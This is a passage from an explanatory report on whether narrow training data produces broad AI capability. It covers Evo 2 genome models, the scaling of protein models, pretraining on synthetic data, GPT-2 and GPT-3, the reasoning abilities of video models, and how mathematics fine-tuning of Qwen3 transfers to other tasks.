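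Brixi and colleagues used this method to test what Evo 2 had learned about genes. Cells read the protein-coding parts of DNA in groups of three letters called codons. Nobody had marked genes or codons in the training data, yet Evo 2's probabilities fell sharply when the researchers changed the codon that starts a gene. Within genes, the probabilities fell less for changes to the third letter of a codon, which often leave the protein the same. The researchers also trained a second network to break Evo 2's activations into simpler components. Some matched the boundaries of coding segments, and others matched common structures in the proteins that the DNA encodes. The components for coding segments also worked on the genome of the woolly mammoth, which was not in the training data.

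Evo 2 was compared with models built to predict the effects of mutations, using a public collection of human variants with known clinical significance. It came fourth for single-letter changes in coding DNA, behind AlphaMissense and two other more specialised models. It came first for insertions and deletions, which AlphaMissense cannot score, and for changes outside coding DNA. Evo 2 is a generalist within biology, and like generalists in other fields, it handles more kinds of problem than its rivals but does worse than some of them on the problems they specialise in.

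Evo 2's knowledge is also limited by its training data. As a precaution, its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. When they tested the model on proteins from human viruses, its scores had no relation to laboratory measurements, even though it had been trained on trillions of nucleotides from the rest of biology.

### Where larger protein models stopped improving

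Larger protein models are not reliably better at judging the effects of mutations. *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists three model families in which performance falls beyond a certain size. In ESM2, a predecessor of ESMC, the 650-million-parameter version beats the 15-billion-parameter one. The 3-billion-parameter xTrimoPGLM beats the versions with 10 and 100 billion, and the smaller ProGen3 models beat those with 10 and 46 billion.

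The way mutations are scored explains this. Larger models reach a lower training loss by giving natural sequences higher probabilities. Suppose a model gives the natural amino acid at every position a probability of 0.999 and spreads the remaining 0.001 evenly over the other 19. Every possible mutation then scores about −9.9, so the scores cannot distinguish harmful mutations from harmless ones. The scores are equally uninformative if a model is so weak that it gives all 20 amino acids the same probability, because every mutation then scores 0.

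The smallest and largest ESM2 models were worse than a mid-sized one at predicting the effects of mutations in PTEN, a human protein that helps prevent tumours. Researchers have measured the effects of thousands of these mutations, about a fifth of which are clearly damaging. The model with 150 million parameters predicted the measurements best, with a correlation of 0.55 for effects on cell growth and 0.46 for effects on the protein's stability. The smallest model, with 8 million parameters, and the largest, with 15 billion, had correlations below 0.3 on both measures.

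Across 154 such experiments, ESM2 models did best on proteins when they gave the natural amino acids a typical probability of about 0.3. Model size made little difference for proteins in that range. The largest models do worse overall because they give more proteins a typical probability above that range.

Other evidence puts limits on this finding. *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins*, which introduced ProGen3, reports that larger versions of the model generated workable proteins from a much wider range of families and gained more from further training on laboratory measurements. *Scaling and Saturation Protein Language Models with Biological Data* trained models on yearly snapshots of a sequence database from 2011 to 2024 and found that more data kept improving predictions of protein function, though unevenly. Serrano, Ciudad and Molina (2024),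 however, found diminishing returns to size in *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?*. Their model with only 35 million parameters predicted sequences about as well as ESM2 with 15 billion.

So protein models have not reached a general limit. But predicting mutations is a biological task very close to the one these models train on, and a lower training loss still made some of them worse at it. This is a reason to be cautious about expecting more scale on narrow data to produce abilities in less related tasks.

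### In-context learning from DNA

One such ability has appeared anyway: in-context learning, or picking up a task from examples in the input with no change to the weights. If a user gives a language model three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, the model will usually give its French translation. Researchers first noticed this ability in models trained on human text, and many have attributed it to special properties of language, such as its parallel phrases.

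Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, tested whether Evo 2 could also learn in context. They needed tasks that a genome model and a language model could both attempt, with no advantage from knowing biology or English. They chose rules that turn one string of eight bits into another, such as "reverse the order" or "flip every bit". They used 30 basic rules and 70 combinations of two, for a total of 100 tasks.

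For Evo 2, two randomly chosen nucleotides stood for 0 and 1, and a third separated the examples. If A is 0, C is 1, G is the separator and the rule is to flip every bit, the input 00101110 becomes AACACCCA and its output is CCACAAAC. The model reads those 16 letters and a G, then more examples in the same form, then a new input, and must produce the next eight letters. The Qwen3 language models got the same problems encoded in randomly chosen digits. Every trial used a fresh assignment of symbols, so neither family could rely on a remembered code, and the final input never appeared among the examples. An answer counted as correct only if all eight bits were right.

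| Model | Parameters | 1 example | 16 examples | 128 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | 1 billion | 13.1% | 22.0% | 30.8% |
| Evo 2 | 7 billion | 14.5% | 25.2% | 41.0% |
| Evo 2 | 40 billion | 15.0% | 26.4% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 13.1% | 16.6% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 13.5% | 20.6% | 32.2% |
| Qwen3 | 14 billion | 14.0% | 22.9% | 33.8% |

In both families, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples. Scores with a single example are mostly luck, because about a quarter of the correct outputs are all zeros or all ones. Breslow and colleagues therefore scored a simple strategy that always repeats the most common output in the examples. This strategy did not improve with more examples. With 128 examples, every Evo 2 model clearly beat it, so the models must have been using the input and not only the overall mix of outputs.

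The same thing happened on the biological task of recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where cells start reading genes. Breslow and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2 a series of human DNA segments, each labelled with a run of one nucleotide if it was a promoter and a run of another if it was not. Guessing would score 50 percent. The model scored 48.2 percent after one example, 63.6 after 16 and 68.6 after 256. When the researchers shuffled the labels on the 16 examples, accuracy fell to 50.2 percent, so the model had been learning from the labels.

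The evidence that Evo 2 learns in context is much stronger than the evidence that it does so better than Qwen3. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 3 points, and the format probably favoured Evo 2, because genomes are long strings of very few symbols, while text rarely contains long runs of two repeated digits. Qwen3 got only one of eight attempts right when the rule was to copy the input, but it copies easily when arrows and line breaks set out the examples. It also did far better when the researchers used actual 0s and 1s, probably because it had met such exercises in its training text. The researchers present their result as proof that Evo 2 has the ability, not as a ranking.

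The models also failed on different tasks. Evo 2 was better at rules that change the whole string, while Qwen3 was better at counting (for instance, when the output depended on whether zeros outnumbered ones) and at shifting a string by one place. Breslow and colleagues suggest that Evo 2 did worse at shifts because they are rare in DNA, since inserting or deleting one letter in a gene changes how the cell reads every codon after it, which usually ruins the protein.

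Breslow and colleagues argue that a model trained on genomes learns to learn from examples because this ability follows from compressing any large body of richly patterned data. A result from Brixi and colleagues suggests how this could work. Most organisms use three codons to mark the end of a gene, but some single-celled organisms called ciliates use only one of them. Evo 2 recognised which convention applied, but for ciliates only when it could read at least 4,000 letters of the surrounding DNA. Good predictions therefore required working out a local rule from the preceding sequence and applying it, which is close to what solving the bit puzzles requires.

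### A way of learning without knowledge of the world

Evo 2's performance on logic puzzles is the strongest counterexample so far to the idea that narrow training yields only narrow ability, because the model was not trained on such puzzles and they have nothing to do with biology. Othello-GPT learned to represent the Othello board, but there is no sign that it could have learned a new game from examples.

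However, Evo 2 acquired a way of learning but no facts about the world outside genomes. Breslow and colleagues deliberately left out tasks that need such facts, like matching countries to their capitals. To use Evo 2 on any problem, a person has to encode the problem in the four letters of DNA and include everything relevant in the prompt. To get legal advice, for example, they would have to encode the law, along with most of what a lawyer knows about people, money and courts.

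The learning is also slow. Even with 128 examples, which cover half of all possible inputs, Evo 2 was wrong more often than right. When the task was to copy a string unchanged, it succeeded in five of eight attempts, whereas a person would see the pattern almost at once. Evo 2 also stopped improving with size beyond 7 billion parameters. The 40-billion-parameter model took about 22 times as much compute to train as the 7-billion-parameter one, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, but both scored 41 percent. Qwen3 was still improving with size, though more slowly.

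Evo 2 shows that training on narrow data can produce an ability that applies outside the data's domain. The model still lacks general capability, because it does not perform well outside that domain and cannot be applied to most subjects.

### Training on data with no content

Other researchers have trained networks on sequences that, unlike genomes, describe nothing real, and then on ordinary text to see whether the first stage helped. Any benefit must come from the form of the data, because the sequences contain no facts to carry over.

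In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) used formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. The most useful one consists of many kinds of brackets. Every opening bracket must later be closed, but pairs may cross, as in ( [ { ] ) }. To predict such a string, a model has to keep track of which brackets are still open. Predicting a sentence can require similar tracking. In "the keys to the old cabinet are missing", the verb has to agree with "keys", several words back.

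A model with 1 billion parameters was trained on 1.63 billion tokens of web text. A second model, trained first on about 0.03 billion tokens of brackets and then on web text, reached the same loss after 1.10 billion tokens in total, 33 percent fewer. Each bracket token replaced roughly 17 tokens of text.

Smaller models, with 160 million parameters, allowed Hu and colleagues to test what made the difference:

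- Random strings made later language learning worse, so not just any warm-up helps.
- The same amount of extra web text in the first stage helped less than the brackets did.
- Strings that imitated the short-range statistics of the bracket language, without obeying its rule, also helped less.
- Strings that simply repeated themselves, such as 123123, did not help.
- Too much bracket training cancelled the benefit.

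The second model also seems to have reused what it learned from brackets. In a transformer, components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Hu and colleagues identified the half of the heads that mattered most for brackets, trained the model on text, and then disabled the other half. The model did much better on text with these heads than with a random half. It still did worse than the complete model, so the disabled heads had learned something useful too.

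In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) started from moving patterns produced by cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at once, each according to its own state and those of its neighbours. The researchers used a 12-by-12 grid with ten possible states per cell, and a small random network supplied the rule. Every training sequence used a new rule and showed the grid at successive moments. A model could therefore predict the next grid only by working out the rule from the earlier grids, so the task was practice at in-context learning. The researchers discarded sequences that a standard compression program could shrink to half their size or less, because those were too repetitive.

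The automata stage used 164 million tokens. Lee and colleagues then reset the layers that convert tokens into numbers and back, so nothing tied to the grid's own symbols remained, and trained the model on text. They report the saving as a speed-up of 1.3 to 1.6 times, which translates into tokens as follows:

| First stage | Parameters | Tokens without it | Tokens with it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
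| Brackets | 1 billion | 1.63 billion | 1.10 billion | 33% |
| Automata | 1.6 billion | 32 billion | About 25 billion | About 23% |
| Automata | 3 billion | 98 billion | About 61 billion | About 38% |

The totals include the first stage, training on automata. This stage greatly reduces the amount of text needed because a model that starts from random weights uses part of its training text to learn how to use context at all. One way models use context is through induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. After reading "Dr Okafor" once, a model with such heads can complete the name the next time it reads "Dr". Lee and colleagues found 22 times as many heads that perform the matching step in models trained on automata as in untrained ones. When they reset the attention layers before the text stage, most of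 the benefit disappeared. Resetting some of the other layers improved results on web text, which suggests that those layers had stored details specific to automata.

Training first on automata also worked better than training first on ten times as many tokens of ordinary text. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model early in training can predict text using shallow patterns, such as which words tend to go together, but can't predict an automaton that way. They also mention an experiment by Bloem, who generated data with randomly initialised networks, in effect random programs, and found that training on this data first also sped up later training.

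Gains on actual tasks were smaller. Given 32 attempts at each school mathematics problem, models solved 37.9 percent with the automata stage and 36.6 percent without it. The improvement on a programming test was not statistically significant. On a varied set of reasoning tasks, with four attempts each, the score rose from 25.9 to 36.5 percent. All these models are small. Leading language models train on trillions of tokens, and at that scale the automata stage might save a similar share of the training text or hardly any.

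In each of these experiments, nearly all the training was still on text. The 3-billion-parameter model was trained on about 370 times as many text tokens as automata tokens to reach the loss in the table. Lee and colleagues hope eventually to do most pretraining on synthetic data and add a small, carefully chosen body of text so that the model learns meaning. Their results don't yet show that this would work. With most of the settings they tried, adding more automata data stopped helping after a point.

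### Science models that start from language

A developer can also build a biology model by specialising a general one. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) presents a reasoning model for biology, drug discovery and turning laboratory findings into treatments. OpenAI calls it purpose-built, but *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* says that an updated version combines GPT-5.5's programming and tool use with stronger medicinal chemistry and genomics, so its abilities are broader than its purpose.

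Given a mutation in a cancer gene, Evo 2 returns a number that measures how unlikely the altered sequence is. A model like GPT-Rosalind can instead read published research on the gene, write a program to analyse a patient's data and explain the result to a doctor. R&D World reports that OpenAI described the drug company Novo Nordisk's use of GPT-Rosalind as a way to connect evidence from the literature, genomics and experiments.

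OpenAI reports that its updated GPT-Rosalind beat GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro overall on its own life sciences tests. If this is right, specialising a broad model helped in its field, unlike much of the earlier medical tuning.

Broad knowledge does not replace what the sequence models learn. The general models that Wiedmann and colleagues tested were no better than chance at finding promoters until they could use a specialist model's weights. A model that starts from language can use Evo 2 or ESMFold2 as a tool, but neither of those could use GPT-Rosalind.

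## Text and video: single domains that demand broad knowledge

A language model's objective is as narrow as Evo 2's, since both only predict the next token in a sequence. Evo 2 learned nothing about money or courts from genomes, but text covers both because people have written about nearly everything they know. Video could be a second domain of this kind, because cameras have filmed a large part of what people do.

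### What the next word can depend on

A language model might have to predict each word of this story: "Marta had twelve eggs and used five in a cake, which left seven. She put them in the freezer by mistake, and by morning the shells had cracked. Her brother broke a bowl that afternoon, and when she asked who had done it, he blamed the cat." It could predict most of the words from grammar and common phrases alone, but three require more. The story and the probabilities below are invented.

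| Word | Useful knowledge | Probability without it | Probability with it | Loss saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seven | 12 − 5 = 7 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| cracked | Water expands when it freezes | 0.05 | 0.60 | 2.48 |
| cat | People who fear blame may shift it | 0.02 | 0.30 | 2.71 |

Training strengthens whatever lowers a network's loss. With enough text, that includes arithmetic, physics and guessing people's motives, even though nobody tells the network that a story contains them. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* describes the theory that language models come to contain a model of the world in this way. Supporters cite benchmark scores and the similar internal representations that large models develop. Othello-GPT gives the theory some support, though only for a board of 64 squares.

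### GPT-2 and GPT-3

Until about 2019, developers usually collected a separate dataset for each language task and trained a system on it. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) suspected that training on single tasks in single domains was a major reason these systems generalised badly. Even language models had mostly been trained on one kind of text, such as news or fiction.

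A system that does many tasks has to estimate p(output | input, task). Text can specify both the task and the input, so the instruction "translate to French", an English sentence and its French translation can form one sequence. Translating then means predicting the last part of that sequence. The loss on the translation is the language model's ordinary loss, counted only over the translation's tokens, so a model with the lowest possible loss on everything also has the lowest possible loss on translations. As with the theorem about generalists matching every specialist, real networks don't reach that minimum. In early experiments, Radford and colleagues found that models learned much more slowly this way than through direct training on the task.

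Web pages sometimes contain accidental demonstrations of tasks such as translation. One page in GPT-2's training data quoted someone who hated the word "perfume" and thought the French "parfum" somewhat better. To collect varied text, OpenAI researchers gathered about 8 million documents from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They trained GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, only on these documents.

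GPT-2 set records on seven of eight language modelling tests with no further training. It scored 55 out of 100 on questions about a passage, matching or beating three of four baseline systems trained on more than 127,000 examples. The best fine-tuned system was close to the human score of 89. GPT-2 summarised articles when the researchers added "TL;DR:" at the end, but the summaries scored barely higher than three sentences picked at random. It correctly answered 4.1 percent of a set of factual questions.

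GPT-2 could translate some French into English despite seeing very little French in training. The researchers had tried to remove every page that was not in English, and only 10 megabytes of French remained, about a five-hundredth of what systems that learn without paired translations normally used. GPT-2 scored 11.5 on a standard measure of translation quality, far below the 33.5 of the best such system.

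GPT-3 followed a year later, with 175 billion parameters, and was trained on 300 billion tokens from web pages, books and Wikipedia. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested the model's in-context learning, typically with 10 to 100 examples of each task in the prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 71.2% | 68.0% |
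| Last word of a long passage | 86.4% | 68.0% |
| Ending of a short story | 87.7% | 91.8% |
| Questions typed into a search engine | 29.9% | 44.5% |

The earlier system in both question-answering rows could search a collection of documents, while GPT-3 had only its weights. GPT-3 could also unscramble words and do three-digit arithmetic, but it struggled to judge whether one sentence followed from another. A bug in a filter let some test material into the training data, and retraining would have cost too much, but Brown and colleagues found that the leaked material made little difference to most scores.

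Othello-GPT, Evo 2 and GPT-3 all learned by predicting the next token, but they differ in breadth because their data describe different things. A narrow objective therefore does not by itself make a narrow model. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, and the narrower Evo 2 took seven times as many, so scale doesn't explain the difference either. But neither OpenAI paper reports training a model of the same size on only one kind of text, so they don't show how much variety a language model needs.

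### Veo 3 and 62 visual tasks

In *Video as the New Language for Real-World Decision Making*, Yang, Walker and colleagues (2024) argued that video could play the role text had played. Video is abundant online, a model can learn from it by predicting frames, and it shows physical detail that is hard to put into words, such as how a scarf settles over a vase.

Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, tested the idea on Veo 3, Google DeepMind's video generator. They gave it a written instruction and a picture to use as the first frame, and it produced an eight-second video. For each of 62 tasks, they generated 12 videos and judged for themselves how many had succeeded.

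| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Sharpen a blurred photograph | 100% |
| Show two robot hands opening a jar | 100% |
| Reduce a scene to its outlines | 92% |
| Solve a 4 × 4 Sudoku | 67% |
| Drive a toy robot to a marked area | 58% |
| Walk a mouse through a maze to some cheese | 17% |
| Pop numbered bubbles in order | 8% |

The range is impressive because Google DeepMind had not trained the model specifically for these tasks. The standard of success varied, however. In a task to get a walnut out of an aquarium, 92 percent of the videos showed someone retrieving it with a tool, but the tool avoided passing through the glass in only 8 percent.

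Seven further tasks had stricter scoring. Veo 3 scored 0.77 at finding edges in photographs, compared with 0.90 for the best specialist. It solved 78 percent of small mazes within ten attempts, compared with 14 percent for its predecessor, Veo 2. Allowing ten attempts can make a model look more capable than it is, though. In a counting task with one to nine animals, Veo 3 got the number right at least once in ten attempts for up to 93 percent of the pictures, but random guessing would do so for 69 percent. On visual analogies, it could apply a change of colour or size but did worse than chance at reflections and rotations.

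Some of the model's failures were basic. It showed a falling glass ending up upright on the floor, unbroken, and a golf ball passing through the neck of a vase too narrow for it. It could not shade a scene according to distance, and when asked to find the word "cheat" in a grid, it highlighted letters at random.

Wiedemer and colleagues compare Veo 3 to early language models, which also trailed specialist models before replacing most of them. They treat Veo 3's scores as a lower bound because the scores depend heavily on how the instruction is worded. On one set of symmetry puzzles, ten versions of the instruction gave success rates from 4 to 68 percent. *Visual prompt engineering for video models* (2026) adds that changing the input picture often helps more than changing the words.

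Later tests of reasoning were less encouraging. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) tested Veo 3 on 12 kinds of reasoning, from geometry to medicine, and found only "some potential". When *Beyond the Last Frame* (2025) counted only the final frame, Veo 3.1 got 66 percent of problems right and OpenAI's Sora 2 got 70 percent. Both fell below 30 percent when every step also had to be valid. In *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026), training on a very large set of reasoning videos improved performance even on kinds of task left out of the training, but performance levelled off well below human level.

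### How much of the result comes from language

Video systems use language in several ways, any of which could supply knowledge that the generator did not learn from the footage itself. A language model often rewrites the user's prompt, a text encoder turns the prompt into numbers for the generator, and the training videos come with captions.

Google's interface for Veo 3 includes a prompt rewriter, and Wiedemer and colleagues accept that the Sudoku solutions probably came from it. For mazes, symmetry and robot navigation, they found that the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve the task from the picture alone. When given mazes as text, Gemini beat Veo 3 on small ones but fell behind on larger ones. The solutions to these spatial tasks therefore probably came from the video generator itself.

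The video generator deserves almost no credit for solving written problems. *Thinking with Video* (2025) reports that another generator, Wan 2.5, solved nearly no school mathematics problems once its prompt rewriter was off. *Pixel is All You Need* (Chu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect across many systems. The researchers gave each system a picture of a card with a printed question and an empty answer box. The video generator MiniMax-H3 filled in 1.4 percent of the boxes correctly by itself and 98.3 percent with a rewriter. When the researchers deleted only the answer from the rewritten prompt, the score was zero.

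The image generators' text encoders often had the knowledge that the generators failed to show. Used as chatbots, the text encoders of four generators answered 86 to 97 percent of the factual questions correctly. Further training taught those generators to copy visible words into the box, but they still got only 0 to 2 percent of arithmetic and factual questions right, even questions they had been trained on. *From Evaluation to Enhancement* (2026) deliberately divides the work, using a vision-language model to reason and a video model to draw the result.

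A network can learn to reason in pictures if its training requires it. Chu and colleagues also trained small models from random weights on images of problems, with no text input. One with 130 million parameters solved 78.6 percent of new word problems when it wrote its working frame by frame, but only about 1 percent when it had to answer in a single frame. These models had practised on the same kinds of problem, whereas ordinary generators train to draw what a prompt describes and seldom have to work anything out.

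The effect of captions is harder to isolate. In *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues built GenCeption by fine-tuning a text-to-video generator on several vision tasks, mostly with synthetic data. GenCeption matched or beat specialist models at estimating distance and the orientation of surfaces, which Veo 3 could not do from a prompt. It trained only on artificial videos of people but also worked on real footage, animals and robots. Its generator was a better starting point than networks that had learned from video without captions. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the link to language, but the networks' different training objectives could also explain the gap. Motion may matter less than expected, since *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (2026) reports similar success with a generator of still images.

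### Why video is a weaker teacher of facts

Sergey Levine, who works on robot learning, has asked why models have learned so much more from predicting words than from predicting video frames. According to notes on his essay *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025) in *Three Controversial Hypotheses Concerning Computation in the Primate Cortex*, his main explanation is that people produce most text, while cameras produce video. A language model can therefore copy conclusions that people have already reached, but a video model would have to work them out from the raw scene.

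A task can take far more computation when a model works with video instead of symbols. In *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained video models from random weights to show a solved 2 × 2 × 2 Rubik's Cube going through nine listed moves. The camera shows only three faces, so a model has to keep track of stickers that are out of view. The largest model, with 1 billion parameters, eventually got every visible sticker right in 83.7 percent of the scored frames. A transformer with 2.8 million parameters, which received the sticker colours as symbols, was right 99.86 percent of the time after 20 moves and needed roughly 8,000 times less computation.

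Prediction loss was also a poor guide to which models had learned the cube. After 1.5 million videos, the 1-billion-parameter model had a lower loss than the 70-million-parameter model but got only 3.67 percent of frames right, compared with 41 percent for the smaller model. This is probably because shapes, edges and smooth movement make up most of what there is to predict in a frame, and a model can improve at those for a long time without tracking any hidden stickers. For text, Brown and colleagues found that models with lower loss generally performed better on tasks. In the story about Marta, the model cannot predict "seven" well by getting better at predicting how the page looks.

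### Code and driving

A model trained only on code would be an intermediate case. A payroll program may contain the line "if hours > 40", and a model that has learned when overtime starts can predict the number. Programmers have written software about tax, astronomy and hospital appointments, but not much about grief. Their repositories also contain a lot of ordinary English in comments, documentation and variable names. Strong programming systems are weak evidence of what code alone can teach, because many of them, including o1-ioi, started from general language models. A cleaner test would be to train one model on a set of repositories and another on the same repositories with the comments removed and every name replaced by an arbitrary label. If only the first model could answer questions about tax, the English would be the source of its breadth.

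In 2020 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, began carrying members of the public without a human driver, using software that had no broad ability outside driving. Most decisions on the road depend on geometry and on where nearby objects will be a few seconds later. Others seem to demand wide knowledge. For example, a ball rolling into the road may mean that a child is about to follow, and a police officer's gesture overrides a green light. These cases are rare in the data, and engineers can handle many of them with a map, a rule or a safe stop.

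Using the training method of language models doesn't change this. In an essay on world models, Peike Li notes that the driving company Wayve treated driving as next-token prediction in its GAIA-1 model and found scaling laws like those for language. Those laws show that the model gets better at predicting road scenes with scale, but they give no reason to expect it to learn unrelated subjects such as contract law.

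### Ng's objection

The computer scientist Andrew Ng doubts that language models owe as much of their range to prediction as this account implies. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, he grants that training on the public web made them far more general than earlier systems. But he argues that developers have now used nearly all of the open web and that further progress is piecemeal. To improve a model in a niche of medicine or finance, researchers find or generate data for that niche, then clean and paraphrase it. To teach a model to use a web browser, they build many simulated environments for it to practise in, whereas people generalise further from much less training.

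If Ng is right, a current generalist is partly a collection of specialisms that its developers added one at a time, much as critics said of Gato. The best evidence against this view is the zero-shot results. OpenAI didn't assemble translation exercises for GPT-2, and even tried to filter out French text, yet the model could translate a little. Some breadth clearly came before any work on particular domains. But GPT-2 translated badly, and Ng places the work in making a weak ability reliable.

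GPT-6 Astra's success as a robot policy doesn't settle the dispute, which for today's models is largely about training data that companies keep secret. Ng's account fits well with the finance and medicine cases, where the gains came from expert labels or a good search engine.

### Which domains demand knowledge of the world

These cases suggest what to look for in a new domain before training a model on it. The data should record many parts of the world. Knowing facts that are missing from the input should often improve the prediction, and by enough to compete with the gains from learning simpler patterns. It also helps if users can express almost any question in the model's input format, since otherwise what the model has learned is hard to use.

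| Training data | Covers many subjects? | Do outside facts often help prediction? | Can it express most questions? | Breadth of resulting models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello moves | No | No | No | One game |
| Genomes | No | No | Only with laborious encoding | Learning from examples, but no general facts |
| Driving | Partly | Seldom | No | Driving |
| Code | Partly | Sometimes | Yes, through comments | Unclear without the English |
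| Video with captions | Yes | Often for appearance and motion, seldom for hidden or written facts | Partly | Many visual tasks, weak reasoning |
| Web text | Yes | Often | Yes | Most subjects people write about |

If coverage alone determined breadth, video models would be about as broad as language models. The column on outside facts better explains why they aren't, and why driving systems stay narrow even though roads are full of people with motives. Designers also partly choose a domain's boundaries. For example, Chu and colleagues got reasoning from pixel data by setting problems whose answers were not in the prompt.

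The table was bound to fit these six domains, because its features come from them. Recorded speech would be a fairer test. People talk about most of the things they write about, so a model trained only on audio should become broad. It should need far more data than a text model, though, because much of its loss would come from voices and background noise.

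## Narrow fine-tuning of a broad model: when gains spread and when they do not

If Ng is right that developers now improve language models one niche at a time, it matters how each round of training affects the model's other abilities. Mathematics is the best-studied case because a program can check the answers. Training a model on mathematics sometimes improves its programming and science, and sometimes damages unrelated abilities.

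### Training Qwen on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of the base model Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning (RL), making 16 attempts at each problem and receiving a reward for a correct final answer. Another learned by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on correct solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B, including the long reasoning before each answer.

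| Test | Base model | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 38.0 | 37.0 |
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 27.9 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
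| CoQA (conversation about a passage) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| HaluEval (spotting false answers) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

Both copies became much better at competition mathematics. The RL copy also improved on all eight tests outside mathematics, though only barely at following instructions, while the SFT copy got worse on six of them.

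Huan and colleagues looked for the cause in the tokens each model chose. At every step the base model ranks all the possible next tokens, so they checked how far down that ranking the tuned model's choices were. The average was about one place for the RL model and 10.6 places for a second SFT model, which had imitated answers without long reasoning. On one test prompt, which asked for a resignation email to a boss, only 14 of the RL model's tokens differed from the base model's first choice. An SFT model differed on 158, and many of these were words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", because it had carried over the deliberation it learned for mathematics.

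In RL, a model trains on its own solutions, so it mostly reinforces what it was already likely to write, while SFT pushes it towards another model's way of writing. That is a plausible explanation, but the learning rate, which sets the size of the updates to the weights, was also 50 times higher for SFT. Both rates are ordinary for their methods, but a higher rate can damage other abilities whatever the method. A fair test would vary the learning rate separately from the method.

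In *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined models trained with RL and with SFT, dividing reasoning into five skills: calculating, listing cases, simulating a process, recalling facts and catching errors. RL kept the five skills fairly balanced. SFT often raised one or two sharply and pushed others, such as simulation, below the base model's level. Neither method's gains in mathematics carried over strongly to tasks that need little reasoning.

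### The Transferability Index

To compare models, Huan and colleagues defined a Transferability Index. For each group of tests g they first calculate the average relative gain,

ΔR_g = average of (new score − base score) / base score

and then divide the gain outside mathematics by the gain in mathematics:

TI_other = 100 × ΔR_other / ΔR_math

A second index, TI_non, does the same for the tests that need little reasoning (the last four in the table). An index of 100 means scores on the other tests rose as much, in relative terms, as scores in mathematics, and a negative index means they fell.

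Recalculating the index for other reasoning from the paper's scores gives about 84 for the RL model and 86 for the SFT model, but the published values are 79.6 and 68.6. By the paper's own formula, SFT therefore transferred to other reasoning slightly better than RL, which reverses the published order. The RL model's relative gains averaged 176 percent on the four mathematics tests (328, 309, 45 and 21) and 148 percent on the four other reasoning tests (35, 37, 511 and 7), and the index is the second average as a percentage of the first. The published indices for tasks that need little reasoning, 29 for RL and −41 for SFT, do match the scores.

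Most of this comes from ACPBench, where the base model scored so low that reaching 65.4 counts as a gain of 511 percent. Without ACPBench, the index for other reasoning falls to about 15 for RL and −0.5 for SFT, so transfer is much smaller and RL leads again.

Dividing by the gain in mathematics also inflates the index when that gain is small. The SFT model that imitated answers without long reasoning improved at mathematics by only 18 percent on average but scored 69.3 on ACPBench. Its index is 741.5, far higher than the index of either model that improved much more at mathematics.

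Huan and colleagues also list indices for 15 models, most of them trained by other groups. On tasks that need little reasoning, the index is negative for all nine SFT models and positive for five of the six RL models. However, all six RL models started from base models, while seven of the nine SFT models started from models their developers had already tuned to follow instructions. Base models are bad at following instructions, so they have more room to improve and less ability to lose than tuned models. The experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base is better evidence because both methods started from the same model.

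### Better reasoning or better formatting

A base model may be able to answer a question but fail to give the answer in the form a scoring program requires. This seems to have happened on ACPBench, where the questions were multiple choice and the base model scored 10.7 percent, less than random guessing would normally earn. Every tuned copy scored between 65 and 69 percent, including the one that had hardly improved at mathematics.

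Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) later tested the same base model on ACPBench in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, and it scored 54.3 percent. Their own RL training on mathematics raised the score to 66.1 percent, a gain of 12 points, compared with 55 in the earlier paper. Neither paper explains why the starting scores differ so much, but most of the original gain probably came from a change in how the model gave its answers.

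Formatting can also exaggerate losses. HaluEval questions require a yes or no answer, so random guessing would score about 50 percent. The SFT model scored 2.3 percent, which is too low to be explained by confusion about the facts, so it must usually have failed to give a usable answer. That failure matters to anyone who needs a yes or no, but it is probably easier to fix than lost knowledge.

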